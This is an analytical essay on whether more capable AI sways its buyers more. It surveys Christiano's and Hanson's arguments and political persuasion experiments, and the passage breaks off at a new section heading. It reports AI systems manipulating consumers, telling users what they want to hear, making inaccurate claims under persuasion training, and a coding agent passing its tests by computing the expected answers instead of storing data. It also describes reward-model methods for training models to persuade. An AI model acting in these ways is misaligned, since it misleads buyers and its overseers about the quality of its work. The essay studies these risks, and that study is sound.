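# Whether more capable AI makes its buyers easier to sway

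## The argument, the two replies and how to tell them apart

People and firms that pay for artificial intelligence (AI) decide what to keep paying for much as they judge a lawyer or a builder, partly by how satisfied they feel and partly by what they believe the work achieved. Developers learn from renewals, ratings and recommendations which systems to build more of. Some also use users' reactions in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, which shapes how it behaves towards users. Buyers' judgments push the market towards good work and honest behaviour only when they follow quality. Some writers on AI expect those judgments to depart from quality more often as the systems grow more capable than the people who buy them.

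Suppose a café owner pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant and asks it to review the lease on new premises. Within a minute, the assistant returns a tidy summary, names four clauses worth negotiating and adds that the owner was wise to look closely before signing. The owner wins concessions on two of the clauses, signs, feels well served and renews the subscription. If the assistant missed a clause that makes the tenant pay for the roof, the owner may find out six years later or never. When renewing, the owner knows a lot about the assistant's speed, layout and manner but very little about its accuracy.

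The buyer, here and throughout, is whoever decides to pay for, keep or recommend an AI product, whether a person or a firm. Sway is the part of the buyer's verdict that comes from how the system presents itself or its work, and not from the quality of the work. With those two terms the argument takes four steps:

1. Buyers reward what satisfies them.
2. Presentation can raise satisfaction without raising quality.
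3. The ability to raise satisfaction in this way grows with capability.
4. Buyers' ability to see through it does not grow as fast.

Sales and ratings therefore become worse guides to quality and good behaviour as AI improves. This can happen even if no AI system lies and no seller intends harm. A developer who keeps whichever version customers rate more highly will select for the ability to sway customers as well as for quality, because ratings reflect both.

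Few people would deny that buyers reward satisfaction or that presentation affects it. The dispute is about rates of growth. On the pessimistic side, Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check the systems is not, and calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who runs an AI company, is arguing for public safety tests and has regulators in mind more than café owners. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR, report a related difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. If specialists struggle to keep up, ordinary buyers probably do too, although a buyer needs to know much less than METR does.

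### Christiano's essay and Hanson's objection

The argument goes back to Part I of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because no quick signal shows that Bob has got it right. Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the advantage that easily measured goals already have. Christiano also notes that making people feel less uncertain is easier to measure than giving them more knowledge, and raising the life satisfaction they report is easier to measure than helping them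 live well.

Christiano then applies this to markets. Profit is a measure of the value that companies deliver to consumers, and for some time it works tolerably. Eventually, he predicts, pursuing it "mostly means manipulating consumers". He also predicts that investors who want to change the world with their returns will end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The investors' case is closer to that of the café owner, whose belief about what the assistant achieved came largely from the assistant. Christiano expects people to notice bad measures and improve them for a while, until this work becomes too complex for human reasoning and also has to rely on trial and error.

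The argument about buyers doesn't depend on Christiano's larger subject, humanity's loss of control over its future, but it shares a weakness with his essay. Clarke notes in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that the essay leaves unclear why people could not stop the trend before it is too late. This question is more pressing in a market, where a buyer can cancel next month, so the pessimist has to explain why the buyer would not want to.

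The economist Robin Hanson raised an early objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have studied for decades what happens when a "principal" pays an "agent" to help. If the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can collect an extra gain, called an agency rent, and the principal may get less of what they wanted. Research has found many things that make the relation harder, such as hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate with one another, but greater intelligence in the agent is not one of them. The standard models assume perfectly rational agents and still yield only modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by picking abler ministers, or by picking from an abler pool, and Hanson suspects the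 child does better. On this view, the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is a special case.

For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson searched at length and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action available to the agent. Because economists have rarely studied less capable principals, the lack of warnings in their work is weak evidence that such principals would be fine. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if smarter AI makes monitoring harder or tasks more complex. They also expect competition to hold rents down, since copying an AI is far easier than training another human expert.

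Answering Hanson's objection still requires evidence about the gap itself, separate from the general trouble of delegating. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, suggests that such evidence might come from comparing how often advisers deposed child monarchs and adult emperors. If they deposed the children no more often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser probably adds little risk. Hanson's own list of what makes agents costlier includes hidden actions and noisy outcomes. A cleverer lease-reading assistant is therefore worse for the café owner only if its cleverness makes its faults harder to see or its manner harder to resist.

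Legal scholars have since used the same frame. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent economics and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### What optimists answer

One reply, the checkability reply, starts from how developers train AI. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. For example, a program either passes independent tests or fails them, and training can use that signal millions of times. Such a result is a checkable outcome, meaning the buyer can test it easily without trusting the system. If Wei is right, AI improves fastest at tasks where buyers least need to trust it, and slowest at tasks where a smooth manner could hide poor work.

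Measurements from late 2026 fit the pattern. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that models in METR's latest tests kept improving fast but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In its strongest form, then, the checkability reply is that a growing share of what people buy from AI will be verifiable work, such as programs that must pass tests, and that flattery can't make up for failing them.

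That last step is mostly implied. Wei's law is about training, and Kapoor and colleagues are asking how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Concluding from these that buyers will be hard to sway takes an extra assumption, which is doubtful because approval is measurable too. Thumbs-ups, renewals and votes are quick and inexpensive to collect in large numbers. Christiano lists persuasion among the easy-to-measure goals for this reason, and Wei remarks that deep learning has optimised virtually anything measurable. AI could therefore improve slowly at reading leases but quickly at pleasing the people who need them read.

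Parekh (2026), in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, splits AI products into coding, where the work can be checked automatically, and everything else, a far larger market with no such check. Even in coding, a program can pass its tests without doing its job. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed its tests. The agent had stopped storing data and was instead calculating the expected answers from a pattern it had found in the test values.

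The market reply starts from the premise that buyers seldom judge alone. One café owner cannot tell whether the assistant missed a clause in a lease, but ten thousand tenants sign leases, some of them end up seeing a lawyer, and the failures appear in reviews. Rival sellers profit from exposing one another. A firm with a lot at stake can hire an expert to audit a sample of the work, and any buyer can use a second AI system to check the first one's output. The strongest form of the reply is that all these checks grow along with AI, so a seller who relies on swaying buyers will face more and more of them.

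No single author in print makes this whole case, but several make parts of it. Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, says that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", though he is speaking of safety in general and relies on regulators as well as customers. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the essay he was discussing, which says that market incentives can line up with safety where people can tell who caused a harm and the law establishes liability. Aviation and self-driving cars are examples of this, while social media is an example of incentives failing to line up with safety without those conditions. Two comments under Christiano's essay make the part of the case about AI as a checker. Rohin Shah somewhat expects the problem to solve itself, since people can use growing AI capability to improve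 their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thinks that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to reverse existing manipulation, such as click-chasing on Facebook. The claim that reviews and ratings keep pace with sway is largely implied. Buyers who are fond of a product's manner are also slower to leave it for a better one, which is a reason for caution about that claim. Narayanan called personality changes "a whole new switching cost" after users protested at losing the "personality" of an older OpenAI model.

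*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives a historical example that supports the optimists. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a wide class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day, and some rounds later he gave up. People do notice when an optimiser has been given the wrong target. But 500 gallons of vinegar is an obvious mistake even to a non-expert, while a lease summary that omits a clause looks the same as a complete one.

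### Which gap, and ability or habit

A capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the person or other AI that judges it. It is easy to mistake evidence about one kind of gap for evidence about the other.

The café example involves the gap between an AI system and a person, which is also the gap Christiano had in mind. A second gap, between the seller's AI and the buyer's AI, matters once the owner asks a different system to review the lease summary. This gap can stay at zero even as people fall further behind AI, provided that buyers can rent models as good as the sellers' and that the checking model does not share the other's blind spots. Shah and Shulman are in effect relying on this. Researchers find it easiest to vary a third gap, between a new model and an old one, by letting similar people talk to each and comparing how far their opinions move. These experiments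 show a trend, but they do not show by themselves that AI has outmatched people, because a newer model may move opinions by offering better evidence, which counts as quality rather than sway.

Ability also differs from propensity, which is how readily a system uses an ability unprompted. Only ordinary use shows a model's propensity to persuade, because instructing it to persuade tests its ability instead. A developer can increase one while reducing the other, for instance by releasing a model that understands people better but has been trained to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

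In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants may be equally able, but they differ in propensity: some are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please the child in the short run, and some are schemers after the money. The child has to tell them apart using interviews and work trials it designs itself, and Karnofsky's point is that it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone is behaving well or only appearing to. The argument about buyers requires only the sycophants. The analogy also leaves out much of what the market reply relies on, because real buyers can read résumés and check references, which Cotra's child cannot do.

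More capable systems need not have worse habits. A comment under Hanson's post gives the abstract of a 2023 paper by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, who gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task. Agents built on either model overrode their principal's objectives, and GPT-4, the later model, held more rigidly to its prior alignment. In that small test, the models differed because of what they had learned in training, and the more capable one did not simply serve its principal less.

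### What a buyer can find out, and when

How far a buyer can be swayed depends on the kind of product. Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers know the quality of a search good before paying, as with the colour of a shirt, and learn the quality of an experience good by using it, as with a restaurant meal. Phillip Nelson made this distinction in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Their standard example is a car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

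A single AI subscription contains all of these. Its price and the languages it handles are search qualities. Whether its spreadsheet formula works is an experience quality, which the user discovers within seconds. The lease review is close to a credence good, as is much medical, legal and strategic advice. The two optimistic replies apply mainly to search and experience goods, where checkable outcomes protect buyers. Reviews also help with experience goods, because customers can read about someone else's bad meal before they pay. But reviewers of credence goods can only report how they felt, so a thousand reviews from café owners who cannot judge a lease would not show whether the AI had reviewed it well. For credence goods, the market has to depend on experts, audits, courts or other AI systems.

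### A model of the verdict

A small model makes the disagreement more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Suppose a buyer's verdict on a product is

verdict = q + (1 − k)s

where q is the quality of the work, s is the sway the system would have over a buyer who checked nothing, and k is the check share, the share of the verdict that rests on evidence the system cannot influence. With k = 1 sway counts for nothing; with k = 0 it counts in full. An honest product has quality 70 and no sway. A flattering rival has quality 67.

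| Sway of the flattering product (s) | Check share (k) | Verdict on the honest product | Verdict on the flattering product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 70 | 67 + 2 = 69 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 70 | 67 + 5 = 72 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 70 | 67 + 2 = 69 |

At first the better product wins. If sway grows from 8 to 20 and buyers check no more than before, the worse product wins. If the check share then rises to 0.9, the better product is ahead again. In general, the worse product wins when (1 − k)s exceeds the difference in quality, where k is the check share, s is sway and the difference here is 3 points. With a check share of 0.75, the better product stays ahead until sway reaches 12, and with a share of 0.9 it stays ahead until sway reaches 30.

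The dispute is therefore whether sway (s) grows faster than the unchecked share shrinks. Sway grew by a factor of 2.5, so to offset this the unchecked share had to fall by the same factor, from 0.25 to 0.10. Each further doubling of sway requires buyers to halve the share they still take on trust, and the last unchecked parts are likely to be credence goods, which are the hardest to check.

The formula overstates how well buyers judge, because it counts quality in full however little they check. The café owner, for example, could hardly see the quality of the lease review at all. But a buyer can be misled and still gain. Suppose both products improve by 20 points, to 90 and 87, with sway at 20 and the check share at 0.75. The worse product now scores 92 in the buyer's eyes and the better one 90, so the buyer picks the worse one but still gets better work than either product offered before.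 Hanson's young monarch may be in that position, with ministers who take credit they do not deserve but run the kingdom better than duller ones would. The four-step argument is only that verdicts become poorer guides, and buyers could still be better off each year.

The same three questions apply to evidence from a laboratory, a shop or a ranking website. Does more capable AI sway buyers more, when the effect of better presentation is separated from that of better work? Do buyers notice, and rate the product lower because of it? Do checks catch up soon enough to change what people buy?

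## Persuasion experiments: whether stronger models sway people more

The argument about buyers depends on more capable AI being better at swaying people. The largest experiments related to this question are about politics. Researchers record what people think of a policy, let them talk to an AI model that argues for one side, and ask them again. A control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups, in percentage points.

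People can change their minds because of better evidence, which is different from being swayed. So the cause of the change in these experiments matters as well as its size.

### What a larger model adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or offering facts and evidence. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

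The researchers measured model size by the number of arithmetic operations used in each model's first stage of training, on text. The largest models used more than ten thousand times as many operations as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

That figure mixes models that their developers post-trained in very different ways. To control for this, the researchers gave open models of several sizes the same post-training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, it added only 0.32, and the interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, includes zero.

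In the version that *Science* published, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. Adding each slope to that baseline gives the following predictions.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Points per tenfold increase | Effect with 10 times the compute | Effect with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
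| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Models with developers' own post-training | 0.32 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The first row is the researchers' own projection, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to their other slopes. Using the interval for all models, a hundredfold increase in compute gives an effect between 12.7 and 14.9 points. The effect grows so slowly that, on the main slope, doubling it from 10.6 to 21.2 points through size alone would take more than four million times the compute.

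Persuasiveness could keep rising slowly for a long time. Each extra unit of compute adds less than the last, but if developers keep multiplying compute at a steady rate, the gain per year stays the same. If compute rose tenfold every two years, the main slope would imply a gain of about 0.8 points a year. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this might stop because of the cost of adding more computing power or a possible psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

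An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers came closer to finding a plateau. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little left to gain there. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes gains that flatten as models grow, and suggests that beyond a certain size, the quality of the training data and specialised training matter more.

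The format probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The 2024 participants read a single message. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the advantage was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. In a conversation, a model can answer objections and add facts, so a larger model can use more of its knowledge. People also consult AI assistants through conversation, so the 2025 slope is the better guide to buyers.

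Size may matter less when the listener is another AI. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) paired seven downloadable models and measured how far one model shifted its decision on a language task after a single exchange with a model that disagreed. Listeners often abandoned their first decision after seeing the other model's answer and explanation. Size did not reliably predict which model would persuade which, and a small model could change a much larger one's decision. The shift depended more on how readily the listener changed its decision than on how persuasive the speaker was. A café owner who asks a second AI to check the first one's review of a lease therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be harder to sway. It is probably safer to have the second model review the lease before it sees the first model's summary.

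### Training counts for more than size

The 2025 experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were about equal in scale but differed in post-training. The older version had an effect of 8.62 points and the newer one 11.76, with a difference of 3.50 in a direct comparison. On the main slope, a gain of that size would take about 160 times the compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), both thought to be considerably larger. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, lists the importance of post-training over size as the first of three main findings.

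Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They collected 56,283 conversations and used them to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts from a conversation so far how much the person's opinion will move. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the open models' starting effect of 7.3 points. Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly ahead of the older GPT-4o. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to proprietary models. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

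A smaller experiment by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had the opposite result about training methods. The researchers showed 835 people texts on ten divisive issues. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on conspiracy material, mainly to stop it refusing to persuade. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but a final stage that taught it to prefer winning arguments over losing ones added no reliable gain. GPT-4's texts moved people no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had about 170 people in each group and no conversation, so it is weaker evidence than the British experiments and doesn't settle which training method works best. Its results do agree with theirs that a small model with the right training can be more persuasive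 than a much larger one.

In these results, making models bigger increases their persuasiveness only modestly, which is some comfort to optimists. But capability also depends on post-training, which makes models better at following instructions, reasoning and using what they know, so a large gain from post-training may itself be a gain from capability. The experiments can't separate the effect of general capability from that of training towards a style that people find convincing, because nobody measured which of them made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive.

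The second possibility is more worrying for buyers. The reward model was trained on people's changes of opinion. A company that uses thumbs-ups or continued use in training can apply the same method to satisfaction, without a larger model. It can collect reactions, learn to predict them, and favour the replies predicted to satisfy people most.

Persuasive training also reduced accuracy. Across all the models, 81% of fact-checked claims were rated accurate. Among open models with identical post-training, larger models made more accurate claims. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the older version's, and the reward model lowered the open models' share by 2.2 points. Telling the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

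The false claims themselves seem to have done little to persuade people. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. AISI suggests that a model producing more and more claims eventually runs out of solid facts and uses weaker material. If so, rewarding a model for an effect that grows with the number of claims is enough to reduce accuracy when listeners do not check them, even if no one intends to deceive.

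### Newer models against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people. Participants talked to a chatbot about one of two American proposals: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. The researchers compared the share of people who then held the chatbot's assigned view with the share in a placebo group. Their points are therefore changes in a share of people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' points are movements along a scale, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be compared directly.

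In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants instead watched a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video in favour of the lower fees. The video raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. For the minimum wage, a survey fault left a blank page in place of the video, so the researchers used the effect of an advertisement from one of their earlier experiments, adjusted for differences between the participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with an average of 13.6 for the chatbots. The unadjusted effect, 9.7 points, was also below the chatbots' average. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models from three of the four companies and had no advertisements.

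| Company and models (August, then November) | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November | Student fees, August | Student fees, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 20.9 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 12.7 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
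| Campaign advertisement | 5.9 | not tested | 13.5 | not tested |

The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the advertisements did. Participants in the first experiment typically spent seven turns with the chatbot and read over 600 words from it, while viewers of an advertisement watched for a minute at most. The chatbots' larger effect may come as much from this extra time as from better use of it. The difference might not matter to a campaign deciding where to spend money, but it matters for judging whether the chatbots were more persuasive because they were more capable.

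The ranking does not follow general ability in any simple way. Claude came first in all four columns. Grok 4 came last in three of them, although xAI had reported that it answered 50.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Gemini 3 ranked in the middle, although Chen and colleagues cite an assessment that it was the biggest jump in general performance for at least half a year. The wording of the instructions made more difference than the choice of company. In the second experiment, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when told simply to persuade and 11.0 points when told to persuade with information, a difference of 9.4 points. The gap between the most and least persuasive companies' models was 6.9 points.

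Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. They point out that in their earlier work an older model, Claude 3.5, was only as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Their two new experiments don't test this conclusion cleanly, because the method and the participants changed along with the models. In August the chatbots argued one fixed side of each issue to everyone, including people who already agreed. In November each chatbot argued against the view that the participant held at the start.

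Grok 4, which was tested both times, shows how much this matters. Its effect fell by 2.0 points on the minimum wage and 6.8 on student fees, even though the model hadn't changed. It also provides a rough baseline for comparing the other models. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. The newer models' leads over Grok 4 also grew on student fees. The later generation therefore looks somewhat more persuasive, but each minimum-wage estimate has a standard error of more than a point, and the November estimates for student fees are far less certain. Part of the apparent improvement could be chance, and part could come from the newer models being better at arguing against someone's existing view.

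### Debaters, canvassers and real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised live and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

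AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still won by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, it beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held around 10,000 such conversations.

In the last experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is more useful for understanding buyers than a change of opinion, because participants gave up money they could have kept. But the sums were far smaller than the price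 of a yearly contract, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, warns that results from donations this small may not generalise to real decisions about giving.

These experiments compare AI with human persuaders and explain where AI's advantage comes from. They weren't designed to show how persuasion changes from one model to the next, so they add little to the slope estimated in 2025. AI's effect across the two debater experiments was 13.9 points, more than the 10.6 points for leading models a year earlier, but the 2026 models all used the information strategy that had worked best in 2025, and they argued about different issues. The 2025 team had already estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points.

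### The number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which eliminated its lead over the coached debaters.

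The limits mostly removed information, reducing the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, and the relation was equally strong among the human groups alone. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any difference between AI and human persuaders. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use information raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

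More claims may persuade people for several reasons. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a person cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the claims are true, the first two are ordinary ways of informing someone, and only the third is clearly sway. The data don't show which explanation is right. But accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well than counting all of them, which suggests that people were not responding to quality alone.

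Participants also did not notice the inaccuracies. The researchers asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. In the café owner's case, this means the check share for accuracy was close to zero during the conversation.

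The limits changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The relation between claims and persuasion is also a correlation over only 13 groups. Chen and colleagues' results don't fit easily with the idea that more claims make an AI more persuasive. They had an AI rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten strategies and found that explicit sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion. The strongest association was with suggestions for action, such as ringing a state representative. Their ratings measured how prominent a strategy was rather than the number of claims, and neither analysis assigned claims or strategies at random. Still, GPT-5 persuaded far less when told to use information, so adding more facts can't fully explain how every model persuades.

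### Ratings given at once and renewals decided later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their experiments. Of those who had talked about politics, 2,782 gave their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

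The 2025 experiments included an earlier follow-up, one month after participants talked with GPT-4o, when 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The two follow-ups used different models and participants, so their results don't belong on a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small remainder lasts much longer.

When sellers collect a thumbs-up or a star rating straight after a conversation, they measure the persuasive effect near its peak, before the buyer has had much chance to find out whether the advice was good. A firm that signs a yearly contract at the end of an impressive demonstration is deciding under much the same conditions. A renewal decided months later should depend less on that first conversation. If sway fades and buyers learn about quality through use, renewals should be a better guide to quality than ratings.

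Subscribers, however, may use the assistant every day rather than once in ten months, and many renew monthly. If, for illustration, a buyer had one impressive conversation a month, 40% of its effect survived to the next, and effects simply added up, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation and stay there while the subscription lasted. Whether effects add up like this is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future work. People might instead get used to an assistant's manner and stop being impressed.

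Political opinions may also fade for reasons that don't apply to opinions about a product. After the experiment, participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and loyalties, all of which could pull them towards their earlier view. But the café owner who believes the assistant reviewed the lease well may hear nothing to the contrary for six years. A belief about a credence good such as this review could therefore last far longer than an opinion about the minimum wage.

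### From opinions about policy to verdicts on the product

In all these experiments the AI argued about something other than itself, whereas buyers judge the AI and its work. The closest data to a buyer's judgment are the ratings participants gave their conversation partner. After the donation experiment, people rated the AI above the canvassers for argument strength, how much they had learned, empathy and enjoyment. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its ratings for argument strength and learning fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while those for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. Some of these drops may reflect impatience with the slower replies. But a seller who watched only these ratings would conclude that longer answers with more claims were better, and would get little warning if the extra claims were wrong.

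That part of the evidence carries over well, because reading a confident, detailed text on an unfamiliar subject is much the same task whether the text concerns immigration or a commercial lease. If the assistant had flagged twelve clauses instead of four, the owner would probably have been more impressed but no better able to tell which ones mattered.

Buyers of an AI product may be easier to persuade than these participants were, because they always know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying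 to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. However, buyers have other reasons to push back, because they bear the consequences of a poor answer.

Critics of the political experiments mostly object that few people outside a paid study would sit through such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds hardly any sign of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections or in foreign influence campaigns. One campaign's chatbots got a response from just 1.7% of the voters they texted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise says that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Linch gives the lack of visible real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense. He also points to evidence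 that laboratory tests may understate the ability. OpenAI's test put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, but when researchers secretly used the model on the Reddit forum that the test imitated, it reached the 98th.

This objection is strong for elections, where a canvasser's hardest task is getting voters to listen. It is much weaker for AI buyers, because a subscriber has already opened the application, asked a question and decided to read the reply.

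Instructions are the biggest limit on applying these experiments to the café owner's case. Researchers told every model to persuade, and in many cases told it how, whereas the café owner's assistant received no such instruction. The experiments therefore measured models' ability to persuade, not their propensity to do it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. The newer GPT and Claude models refused almost every time, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Developers can evidently train a model not to use an ability it has.

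But they have strong reason to do so when the subject is terrorism, because a single compliant answer can cause a scandal. An assistant that makes its lease review sound slightly more thorough than it is causes no scandal, and the customer may rate it higher. Training on ratings could therefore encourage this habit even if no one instructs the model to persuade, and sycophancy is one form it might take. The political experiments show that models can persuade, that this ability grows slowly with size and sometimes quickly with training, and that people are poor at noticing during a conversation when the claims that impress them are false. The experiments can't show how often training encourages this habit.

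## Book buyers advised by a chatbot

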